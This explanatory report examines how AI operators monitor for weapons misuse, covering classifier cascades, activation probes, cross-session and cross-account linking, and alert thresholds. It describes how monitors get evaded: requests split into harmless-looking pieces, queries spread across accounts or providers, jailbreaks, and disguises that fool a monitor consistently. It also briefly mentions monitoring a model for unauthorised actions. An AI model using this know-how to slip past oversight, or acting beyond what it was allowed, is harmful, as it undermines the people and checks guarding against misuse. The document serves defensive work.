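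OpenAI tested the topic classifier on examples resembling live traffic, with synthetic labels marking each as biology or non-biology. It then chose a threshold to catch at least 95% of the biology examples, which gave the recall of 96.0%. About a quarter of what the classifier escalated was unrelated to biology, but the reasoning monitor could release it.

The reasoning monitor, with a recall of 83.8%, missed about one in six of the exchanges it should have caught in its harder test. Multiplying the two recall figures would not give the recall of the whole system, because the topic classifier's test measured how well it recognised biology of any kind, and the monitor's test contained far more hard cases than normal traffic does. Neither test shows whether the 4% of biology that the topic classifier missed was more or less dangerous than the rest.

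OpenAI reused both monitor models for GPT-5 without testing them further, so the figures in the GPT-5 card come from ChatGPT agent. The monitors can be reused because they work on text, whichever model wrote it. But a new model may phrase its answers differently or give more detailed help, and the old test would not show whether the monitors handled those answers equally well.

In GPT-5's programming interface, which lets other companies build products on the model, OpenAI may hold back an answer to a flagged user until the monitor has finished checking it. In other cases, it may run the check while the model writes and interrupt if necessary, which is faster but can let some text through first. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI acknowledged that forbidden information might briefly appear in a summary of the model's reasoning or in the visible record of its actions, even when the monitor blocked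 the final answer. The company thought such fragments were unlikely to contain enough detail to cause harm.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that persistent experts could get the model to break the biological safety rules. The reasoning classifier identified the most serious of these jailbreaks, and the final configuration blocked all the high-severity ones OpenAI had verified. This supports training the model and its monitor separately, since attacks that defeated the model did not defeat the monitor. However, the card gives no recall figure for biology and no count of the attacks, so readers cannot tell whether the monitor improved on the previous year's 83.8%.

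Activation classifiers brought the larger changes. OpenAI first used them to pause suspicious answers in two GPT-5.6 models and kept them for GPT-6 Astra. It trains and tunes them separately for each model, because the same text produces different activations in different models. An operator can reuse a text classifier in its next release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. An outside company that has access only to a model's text cannot build an activation classifier.

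Astra's first stage is also broader. Its design covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, whereas OpenAI's 2025 descriptions of the topic classifier mention only biology. It combines topic classifiers based on activations with an updated text classifier, and it escalates an exchange if any of them flags it. This rule increases both recall and false alarms, which is a sensible tradeoff in the first stage of a cascade. It works best when the classifiers miss different cases, as Anthropic's probe and text classifier did.

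The second stage changed less. OpenAI says Astra's reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's in offline tests. In biology and chemistry, the monitor also restricts some dual-use help that the model's training might allow, although verified organisations can apply for wider access.

OpenAI trained Astra to work with two refusal boundaries. The stricter one covers more dual-use biology, and the company can switch it on in high-risk situations. At the normal boundary, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biological test prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones, compared with 94.3% and 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, handling 97.8% of them without an unnecessary refusal, down from 98.9%. These figures describe the model without its monitor, so the cascade still has to catch the remaining unsafe responses.

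### Comparing probes with text monitors

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine probes with text monitors, so it is unclear how well a probe would do alone. The most detailed recent comparison comes from cybersecurity. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that their company, Reflection AI, built for its Beam model.

Anthropic's linear probe scores each token from that token's activations and needs a separate averaging step to take account of earlier scores. By contrast, Reflection's probe keeps a compact summary of the conversation and updates it at every token, so an early message can affect a much later score. It is still small, with about 350,000 adjustable values.

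The researchers also labelled their training data more finely. They divided records of AI agents' work into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and used a language model to label each passage separately. If a user makes a harmful request and the model refuses, a single label for the whole conversation would train the probe to treat the refusal as harmful too. Separate labels train it to flag the request but not the refusal, so that the system can let the refusal through.

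On the main test, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a text monitor, detected 72.7%. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of harmless agent records in a separate calibration set. In the test, the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless records, which were deliberately challenging. At the same setting, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. An operator who could not tolerate a 5% false-positive rate would need a stricter threshold.

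The 20-percentage-point gap does not show that activations are more informative than text. The probe had trained on more than a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 received only a written policy and one chance to judge each passage. The test labels also came from the same process as the probe's training labels, so the probe had learned where that process draws the line for harm. Anthropic's comparison was more even because its text classifiers had been trained for the task. In that comparison, the larger classifier slightly outperformed the probe.

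Alfano and colleagues found a different result for isolated requests, which are more like single chatbot questions than long agent sessions are. They tested 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests and 750 harmless ones. At the stricter of two settings, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 57.6% of the harmful requests but flagged only 0.13% of the harmless ones. All three text monitors did better than the probe across the range of false positive rates below 10%. An operator screening very many mostly harmless questions needs a rate at the low end of that range, so these results favour a text monitor for the final decision.

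The probe's main advantage is that it can run continuously. With 64 simultaneous users and one extra graphics processor, it reduced Beam's output by 0.6%. When it shared the model's existing processors, it reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

The numbers do not transfer directly to biology or chemistry. A harmful cyber session often contains visible actions, such as commands that delete data, while a biology exchange may consist entirely of advice that someone will follow in a laboratory. Alfano and colleagues leave biological weapons to future work and say that a probe for them would need its own training data, policies and tests.

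## Linking queries across sessions and accounts

A classifier that screens one exchange at a time can catch only the harm visible in that exchange. One person can ask several questions that each have an ordinary use but add up to help with a weapon. To detect this, the operator has to look at the questions together.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much a monitor can miss when it looks at each session separately. They tested detectors on 336 user histories, about half of them harmful. A language model that judged one session at a time had 96.2% precision but only 44.6% recall. The harmful histories involved phishing and a crude incendiary weapon, not biology or chemistry.

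The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking campaign against thirty targets in which the attackers gave Claude small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

An operator can link the turns of one conversation, the conversations of one user, or the activity of several accounts. Each wider scope adds evidence but takes more resources, and an operator that links accounts may attribute one person's questions to someone else.

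### Following one conversation

A sequential monitor rescores the whole conversation each time a new message arrives, so its score for a follow-up such as "What should I change?" reflects the earlier messages.

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors, which are language models that work from a written prompt and are cheap enough to run at every turn. After each user request, the monitor estimates how likely it is that the requests so far serve a harmful goal. The team tested it on DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for AI agents, each rewritten as a series of innocent-looking requests. An alarm counted as a success if it came no later than the request that made the goal achievable.

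In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared the 2025 prompts with other designs. They took 582 harmful series and 583 harmless ones from DecomposedHarm and had Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, write the agent's replies and simulate its tools. The harmful series had 3 to 13 requests, with a median of 7. Gemma 4 was also the monitor in the results below. Each figure is for the most favourable threshold that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations.

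| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations caught | First alarm at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| All requests and tool results so far (a 2025 prompt) | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| The whole conversation, judging the requests together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |

Including the earlier turns raised the monitors' recall from 78.4% to about 95%. But a false-positive rate of 10% would produce 100,000 false alarms for every million harmless conversations. These figures do not measure how many attacks the monitors would catch at a false-positive rate an operator could handle.

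The last column shows how often the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carried out the goal. Most of the mistimed alarms were early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Fixing the thresholds in advance, instead of choosing the best ones afterwards, lowered the share of well-timed alarms by about 12 percentage points on average. An early alarm is a serious fault in a system that cuts users off automatically. It matters less if the alarm goes to a reviewer, who can wait to see what the user asks next.

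In most tests, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the model refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. An operator looking for weapons attempts might disagree, since a user who keeps rephrasing refused requests may deserve attention.

Rereading the whole conversation at every turn takes more computation as the conversation grows. With 20 turns of equal length, the monitor processes 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 turns' worth of text instead of 20, although it can save some work by reusing earlier calculations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes an approach that needs less computation because it keeps a compact record of how far the topic has drifted in each session, what the model has disclosed and whether its refusals have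 softened. Tests of such a monitor should measure how soon it raises an alarm, as well as whether it raises one.

*SpecGuard* (2026) reduces each turn to a set of true-or-false statements, then checks whether the sequence matches a forbidden pattern defined by an explicit rule. A hypothetical rule might raise an alarm when a user rewords a refused request and the model then answers it. The software needs to store only how much of the pattern has already occurred. When a rule matches, it reports the turns responsible, so a reviewer knows where to start reading. However, it cannot detect a pattern that nobody has written a rule for.

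A monitor can also guide the model during a conversation. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a trained monitor, TrajSafe, that reads the exchange so far and gives the model feedback before each answer. It may do nothing, suggest asking about the user's purpose, steer the answer towards safer content or recommend a refusal. This gives the operator options between answering in full and blocking the request, which could be useful in dual-use biology.

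### Summarising one user's history

A monitor that follows one conversation loses its evidence when the user starts another. Anthropic's answer was hierarchical summarisation, which Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described in February 2025 in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. The company developed it after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer, because individual actions revealed so little about a user's purpose. For example, a user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or generating fraudulent advertising clicks.

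The method has two stages. A language model first summarizes each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens, noting the user's apparent intent and any real-world outcome. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report classifies the potential harm by severity and cites the interactions that support its conclusions. A reviewer who finds the report worrying reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

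This approach can reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic instructs the model to flag clearly harmful activity even when the written guidance does not mention it. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors, which the guidance did not explicitly cover. A classifier that gives a single score for a fixed category would be less likely to flag them.

Human raters judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. At that accuracy rate, a user with 300 interactions would have about 12 summaries that were not accurate enough. Anthropic found the overall reports highly reliable but did not publish a comparable figure, because the reports contain broader inferences that are harder to check.

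An outside test also supports hierarchical summarisation. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that it improved the detection of harmful computer tasks, and that Claude 4 Sonnet benefited more than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method may therefore become more useful as models improve, even if its design stays the same. Sumers and colleagues said Anthropic was extending it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, partly to help specialists refine their idea of what an attacker might do, but they gave no results for those areas.

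### Carrying warnings into later conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which, unlike a report for reviewers, can change how the model answers the user's next question. These are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, written by a model trained in safety reasoning and kept for a limited time. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. An ordinary-looking request may then get a more cautious answer because of what the user said in an earlier conversation.

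In tests spanning several conversations, the notes and related training improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of potential harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so if the 52% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 20% to about 30% or from 60% to about 91%. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

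GPT-6 Astra has a similar safeguard, which OpenAI calls safety context, that combines warning signs from different conversations. The system card reports tests of it on self-harm and violence. OpenAI had said in May that it might explore similar methods for biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards had become better at handling context across conversations, but its example is cyber misuse, where the monitors now take in more context for high-risk users. For biology and chemistry, the system card instead says that an account that reaches a set level of risk may go to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer.

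Extending the notes to weapons would raise the question of how long to keep them. OpenAI thinks an attacker would probably need repeated help with several steps. If those requests were spread over a long period, short-lived notes could expire before the pattern emerged. Keeping the notes longer would preserve the pattern, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them.

### Scoring users over time

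An operator can also reduce each user's history to a running score. Suppose that a monitor gives every exchange points according to its risk, and that old points lose a tenth of their value each day:

S(today) = 0.9 × S(yesterday) + today's points

A virologist whose routine work earns 1 point a day eventually settles at a score of 10, the solution to S = 0.9 × S + 1. A newcomer who asks three 3-point questions on the first day scores 9. The virologist passes that score after 22 days of routine questions, with no change in their work.

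The ranking changes if the operator compares each user with similar users. If virologists average 10 and newcomers average 1, a virologist who scores 10 is average, while a newcomer who scores 9 is 8 points above average.

The operator could instead raise the scores of users who ask about several stages of a weapons effort, since scientists tend to specialise. One simple rule multiplies the score by the number of stages covered. If the virologist asks only about producing microbes and the newcomer asks about three stages, the virologist's score becomes 10 and the newcomer's becomes 27.

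| Method | Virologist | Newcomer | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running score | 10 | 9 | Virologist |
| Points above similar users | 10 − 10 = 0 | 9 − 1 = 8 | Newcomer |
| Score × stages covered | 10 × 1 = 10 | 9 × 3 = 27 | Newcomer |

Comparing similar users also makes it easier to see when an established user's queries change. If the virologist began earning 3 points a day, the score would rise to about 20 in a week, 10 points above the average for virologists. Anyone can claim to be a virologist, so the operator needs better evidence, such as a verified institutional affiliation, to choose the right comparison group.

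The credit for covering several stages depends on what the user asks. If all three of the newcomer's questions concerned one stage, they would still score 9 and rank below the virologist. A biodefence researcher who scored 10 and asked about four stages would reach 40 and outrank both. An operator might therefore use both adjustments, comparing the biodefence researcher with others in biodefence. The operator would decide separately where to set the cut-off.

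A score whose points fade quickly is better at detecting bursts of activity than slow projects. If the newcomer asks nothing more, their score falls from 9 to below 5 in six days, which is sensible if the questions came from passing curiosity. But a user who asks one 3-point question every ten days never scores above about 4.6, even after a year.

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a permanent inventory for each user instead. Experts first list the components needed for each type of attack. A language model then reads the assistant's answers from each session and marks the components they supplied. If an attack had four components, a session that supplied only the first would be recorded as 1000, and one that supplied only the third as 0010. The combined inventory would be 1010, or two out of four. Each component counts only once, so repeating a question would add nothing. Magnet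 flags the user when the inventory contains a set share of the components for any attack.

Magnet does not use users' stated purposes, which makes it harder to mislead with a false explanation. But refused requests are not added to the inventory, so it would not show that someone had repeatedly tried and failed to get help. The operator would need to record refusals separately.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a detector that keeps only the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history and uses a language model to assess them together.

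| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet's inventory | About 95% | 75.0% |

Combining evidence from several sessions made a large difference, but the method of combining it mattered much less. Magnet's advantage of 3 percentage points amounts to roughly five of the about 168 harmful histories in the test. Repeated messages reduced Magnet's recall less than the 20-message detector's. At the highest level of repetition, Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the 20-message detector's fell from 59% to 43%.

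These histories are too short to show that a biodefence laboratory could eventually tick every item in a permanent inventory through years of legitimate work. The expert lists also cover only attacks that someone has already analysed. Isak and Dressman propose extending the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, where they expect its success to depend heavily on how well experts identify the components.

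### Grouping conversations from many users

Following individual users does not reveal that dozens of accounts are doing the same thing. Semantic clustering groups conversations by meaning, whoever wrote them. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced, is an early example of its use on AI conversations. It works as follows:

1. **Summarise.** A language model extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user wants done. The software also records simple facts, such as the number of turns.
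2. **Embed.** Another model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. **Group.** An algorithm called k-means starts with a chosen number of central points and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each point to the average position of its conversations, and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
4. **Label.** A language model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description. Clio then arranges thousands of small groups under broader headings.
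5. **Inspect.** Analysts sort and colour the groups by features such as size, growth or the share that a safety classifier has flagged, and look more closely at unusual ones.

Software measures how close two embeddings are by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. If each embedding had only two numbers, comparing (0.8, 0.6) with (0.6, 0.8) would give 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, while comparing (0.8, 0.6) with (−0.6, 0.8) would give 0. When embeddings are scaled to the same length, as these are, a higher result means a closer meaning. Two conversations can therefore be close even if they share few words.

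In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations in several languages, Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so an operator can afford to run it regularly. Clio excludes some customers with zero data retention contracts.

Anthropic used Clio to find many accounts generating search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and the company removed them. For safety work, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum group size, which is one of its privacy protections, and lets authorised staff trace results back to accounts. The company does not act automatically on a group, because some of its members may be innocent.

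Clio also helps check other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate conversations for signs of harm, then compared the average rating in each group with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the comparison showed that the classifiers flagged harmless requests for résumé help and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A biology team could use the same comparison to find a branch of research that its classifier wrongly flags.

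Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it groups conversations less well when their topics are unusual. One remedy is to run it on a narrower set of conversations, as Anthropic did before the 2024 US election with those about politics and voting. An operator could do the same with conversations that its topic classifier had marked as biology or chemistry, so that small groups would not be lost among millions of conversations about other subjects.

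Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue for detecting outliers directly, by measuring how far a query's embedding lies from those of everyday queries. They do not test this approach. It could pick out a rare request that belongs to no group, but original scientific research would often look unusual too.

### From periodic analysis to live monitoring

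*Urania* (2025) extends Clio with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published result. In one demonstration, the system produced about 4,000 summaries and grouped them under some 70 broad headings. This approach suits research on how people use AI in general, but it is a poor way to find one dangerous user because it is designed to hide each individual's influence.

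Brown and colleagues adapted clustering for live monitoring by comparing each new request only with the centres of existing groups. With 5,000 groups, this would take 5,000 comparisons per request. Regrouping all past conversations after every new request would be too slow, since a million conversations make about 500 billion pairs.

An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then adds the request to the nearest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough, and keeps the most suspicious examples from each group. When a new request scores highly, or several moderately suspicious examples accumulate, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to allow the request. About 99% of requests skip this step, so most users notice almost no delay.

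The researchers tested the group monitor on simulated traffic containing cyberattacks spread across accounts. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 to 1, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and interrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor using the same language model caught 75% of the attacks and interrupted 2.7% of harmless conversations. At 100 to 1, the group monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor 55%, and both interrupted about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

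Grouping helped, but these false-positive rates are far above the 0.05% of live queries that Anthropic's finished classifier system refused. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrowed as the volume of harmless traffic became very large, and weapons queries are much rarer than 1 in 100 in real traffic. The grouping system may therefore be more practical for choosing conversations to review than for blocking users automatically.

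Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and groups. Related requests sometimes landed in neighbouring groups, so the team made the system check several groups at once. Ambiguous examples also stayed in the groups' memory and caused false alarms, so the team removed duplicates and ranked the rest by how suspicious they were. The testers also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts accumulated, because attackers reused variations of the same trick under different accounts.

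The same approach might not work as well in biology, because thousands of scientists ask similar questions about the same organisms and their conversations would fall into the same groups. Similar subject matter therefore does not show that two accounts belong to the same person, though similar wording or an identical complicated prompt may suggest coordination.

### Linking accounts by shared infrastructure

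To link queries across accounts, the operator needs account data. Isak and Dressman name payment methods, device fingerprints (combinations of technical details that help identify a device), login tokens and network addresses as possible links. They leave testing these links to future work, and their detector assumes that each person uses one account.

Links between accounts vary in strength. Two accounts that use the same payment card and the same device are probably connected. A shared network address is much weaker evidence, because everyone in a university building or on a commercial privacy service may share it. An operator can treat a weak link as a reason to look for others, and combine the accounts' histories only when several links connect them.

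Both missed links and false links distort the running score. If the newcomer had asked each of the three questions from a different account, each account would score 3, and linking them would restore the total of 9. But if the operator treated a department of 30 virologists as one user because they shared an address, their ordinary work would score 300. Their questions would probably also cover more stages than any one person's, so credit for covering several stages would inflate the score further.

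When a business builds a product on a model, queries from many people can reach the model through a single account. A homework app might send questions from thousands of biology students this way, making it look as if one person were asking an unusual number of biology questions. OpenAI lets these businesses attach a safety identifier to each end user's traffic, so that it can attribute behaviour to an individual and avoid penalising everyone else. The identifier is optional, so the model's operator often depends on its customers to link queries to individual users.

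OpenAI says that its separate monitor for unauthorised actions by the model cannot join certain API requests into a complete sequence, because they carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks each request individually. A company can also link only the queries in its own logs, so if a person divides their questions between two companies' models, neither company has the whole series.

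## Setting alert thresholds

Most monitors produce a score, and the operator decides how high it must be before anyone acts on it. A low threshold catches more attackers but also flags more harmless users. Because attackers are rare, a threshold that looks strict in a test can still produce more false alerts than reviewers can handle.

### Why most alerts are false

Bayes' rule gives the precision of a monitor, the share of its alerts that are correct:

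precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The fraction's numerator is the share of all accounts that are both malicious and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all accounts that are harmless but flagged.

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 10 of which belong to people trying to make a weapon, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 9 of the malicious accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.09%. At half an hour per alert, one reviewer would need about 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years, to check them all.

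Better recall would barely improve precision, because a monitor that caught all 10 attackers would still raise 10,000 false alerts. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision tenfold, to 0.9%.

If a second stage keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 8 true alerts and 100 false ones remain. Reviewing them takes 54 hours, and about one in 13 is true. The second stage also causes the system to miss about one more attacker.

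Many alerts are wrong even when abuse is common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, estimates that 8% of real queries are malicious. In its example, only 44% of flagged queries are malicious. Weapons queries are a small fraction of that 8%, so it is much harder to make a weapons monitor's alerts accurate.

Together, the two stages in the invented example wrongly flag one harmless account in 100,000. In June 2025, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said that 99% "or even one in 100,000 performance" was not enough and that the company needed near perfection, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. He could have meant false alarms or missed attacks. One false alarm per 100,000 harmless accounts is manageable here, but missing only one attack in 100,000 would be far better than what OpenAI measured that summer,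 when its reasoning monitor missed about one in six cases in a hard test. Heidecke added that human monitoring had to catch what automated detection missed, so his standard makes more sense as a goal for the whole system than for any one classifier.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 54-hour estimate assumes that the second stage removes 99% of the false alerts it receives. It may remove fewer, because the features that made an innocent account look suspicious in the first stage may do the same in the second.

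Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 false alerts come from scientists whose work closely resembles weapons work. If the second stage keeps 80% of these and 1% of the rest, 800 + 90 = 890 false alerts remain, and review takes about 450 hours instead of 54. If the second stage kept every false alert from the first, review would take about 5,000 hours, the same as with no second stage.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how much harmless sessions that resemble attacks matter in a related task, detecting hijacked AI agents. One detector scored an attacked session higher than a harmless one about 88% of the time. But when 2% of sessions were attacks and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. This share, called precision, was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled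 attacks. A precision figure for a biology monitor therefore means little unless the operator says how many working scientists were in the test, since their harmless queries can resemble misuse.

The number of harmless sessions tested limits how low a false positive rate an operator can claim. Alfano and colleagues found that one text monitor flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was still 0.12%, which would mean 12,000 false alerts across 10 million sessions. To support a claimed rate of one in 100,000, an operator would need to test several hundred thousand harmless sessions without a false alert.

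Readers also need to know whether a false positive rate is per exchange, per session or per user. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of exchanges, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless users who have 100 exchanges each. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds for whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

### Adding up evidence

An operator can wait for several suspicious queries before acting on an account. Bayes' rule has a convenient form for this:

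new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a malicious user's query than a harmless user's. Suppose the monitor flags 30% of malicious users' queries and 10% of harmless users' queries, a ratio of 3. Five independent flags multiply the odds that a user is malicious by 3⁵ = 243. If the probability started at one in a million, as in the invented case, it is now about one in 4,100. It would take 13 such flags to make the user more likely malicious than not.

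Software usually adds the logarithms of likelihood ratios instead of multiplying the ratios. A running score can therefore measure accumulated evidence if the points for each query are based on its likelihood ratio and not just on how alarming it sounds.

Unflagged queries are also evidence. In this example, each one multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, so a user with 5 flagged queries and 20 unflagged ones ends up at only 1.6 times the starting odds. A monitor that counted only flags would mostly pick out heavy users.

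Requiring more flags before an alert quickly reduces false alerts, but a high enough threshold also misses malicious users. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses this tradeoff with a standard model of random, independent events. The table applies that model to invented users, with harmless users averaging one flag a month and malicious users averaging five.

| Flags required in a month | Harmless users flagged | Malicious users caught |
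|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 56% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 13% |

With 10 million users, requiring eight flags would produce about 100 false alerts but catch only one or two of the 10 attackers. The two-stage system caught eight with the same number of false alerts, so improving the signal is more effective than counting weak ones.

### Why professionals break the sum

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the flags are independent, meaning that among harmless users, one flagged query doesn't make the next more likely. A virologist's flags aren't independent because the queries all come from the same project. If the first query triggers a flag, the next four probably will too, and those extra flags add almost no information about the virologist's intentions.

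A small number of such users can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose that one harmless user in 1,000 is a specialist whose queries trigger a flag 90% of the time, while the rate for other harmless users stays at 10%. The monitor is still about three times as likely to flag a single query from a malicious user as one from a harmless user. But the chance that a harmless user's first five queries all trigger flags rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 60 in 100,000, almost entirely because of the specialists. For a malicious user, the chance is 243 in 100,000. Five flags in a row therefore multiply the odds that a user is malicious by about 4, not 243, and the probability is about one in 250,000, roughly a sixtieth of what the simple sum gives.

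An operator can reduce false positives among specialists by comparing them with one another, or by counting repeated questions about one project as one piece of evidence. A different kind of evidence, such as an attempt to hide a DNA order from the supplier's checks, counts for more than a sixth question about the same virus.

The independence assumption can also overstate a monitor's effectiveness. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an attacker who needs 100 answers. If each query independently has a 5% chance of reaching a human auditor who recognises it, the attacker's chance of escaping notice is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. The monitor would then catch 99.4% of attackers despite missing 95% of their queries.

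That result depends on each query being a new chance to catch the attacker, which isn't the case if one disguise works every time. In the extreme case, a monitor that always recognised one attacker in 20 and never recognised the other 19 would still catch 5% of queries on average, but only 5% of attackers. Redwood Research accepts that the scheme fails against someone who can consistently fool the monitors. The scheme relies on attackers having few chances to practise before they lose their accounts.

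### Different actions need different thresholds

An operator needs more evidence to report someone to the police than to block an answer, because a mistaken report can do lasting damage rather than just annoy the user.

Let *p* be the probability that the user is malicious, *M* the cost of failing to act against a real attacker and *F* the cost of acting against a harmless user. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which gives this threshold:

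p = F / (F + M)

The table uses invented costs, with *M* set at 10,000 times the cost of wrongly blocking one answer.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm (*F*) | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Block an answer | 1 | 0.01% |
| Send the account to a reviewer | 10 | 0.1% |
| Suspend the account | 1,000 | 9% |
| Refer the user to the police | 10,000 | 50% |

In the hypothetical case, an account flagged by the first stage has a 0.09% chance of being malicious. That is high enough to justify blocking an answer but slightly too low to justify a review. After the second stage, the chance is 7.5%, which justifies a review, but the reviewer would have to find more evidence to justify a suspension. For referral, the operator also has to meet a legal test, however it weighs the consequences itself.

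The results depend heavily on *M*, and people disagree about it by many orders of magnitude. If *M*, the harm from a miss, were 10 million instead of 10,000, the threshold for suspension would fall to 0.01%. The operator would then suspend all 10,000 harmless users flagged by the first stage to stop nine attackers. Suspending them would be wrong if milder measures could prevent most of the harm. Once the operator has blocked the dangerous answers and sent the case to a reviewer, *M* for suspension should include only the harm that would remain. As another intermediate measure, OpenAI can apply stricter refusals to GPT-6 Astra users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

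*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper on cyber misuse, chooses the threshold with the lowest weighted average error, giving missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50. A hypothetical threshold that misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary traffic would have a weighted error of 5 × 10 + 50 × 1 = 100. A stricter one that misses 15% and flags 0.2% would have a weighted error of 5 × 15 + 50 × 0.2 = 85, which makes it the better choice.

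Weighting the false-positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate can make sense because ordinary users vastly outnumber attackers. A one-point rise in the false-positive rate therefore affects far more people than a one-point rise in the miss rate. For biological weapons, a miss could be much more harmful, which could justify a different balance.

The Google researchers gave a weight of only 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. This weight affected the final test scores but not the cut-off, because the data used to choose the cut-off contained no such questions. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts but 6.7% of short harmless questions that resembled attacks. Security professionals would therefore see far more false alarms than the average user, and biologists could face the same problem with a weapons monitor.

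Instead of weighing the consequences of misses and false alarms, an operator can limit one error rate in advance. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes how to set a threshold that limits either the false-alarm rate or the miss rate. In the paper's tests, requiring few misses increased false alarms. Operators have very few realistic examples of weapons attempts with which to calibrate a limit on misses, even though such a limit seems ideal for detecting them.

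### How many alerts reviewers can handle

Reviewers' time can limit how low an operator sets the threshold before cost does. Suppose five reviewers each spend six hours a day on alerts, and each alert takes half an hour. Together they can handle 60 alerts a day. If 200 arrive each day, the operator must raise the threshold, hire more reviewers or let a backlog grow while potential attackers keep asking questions.

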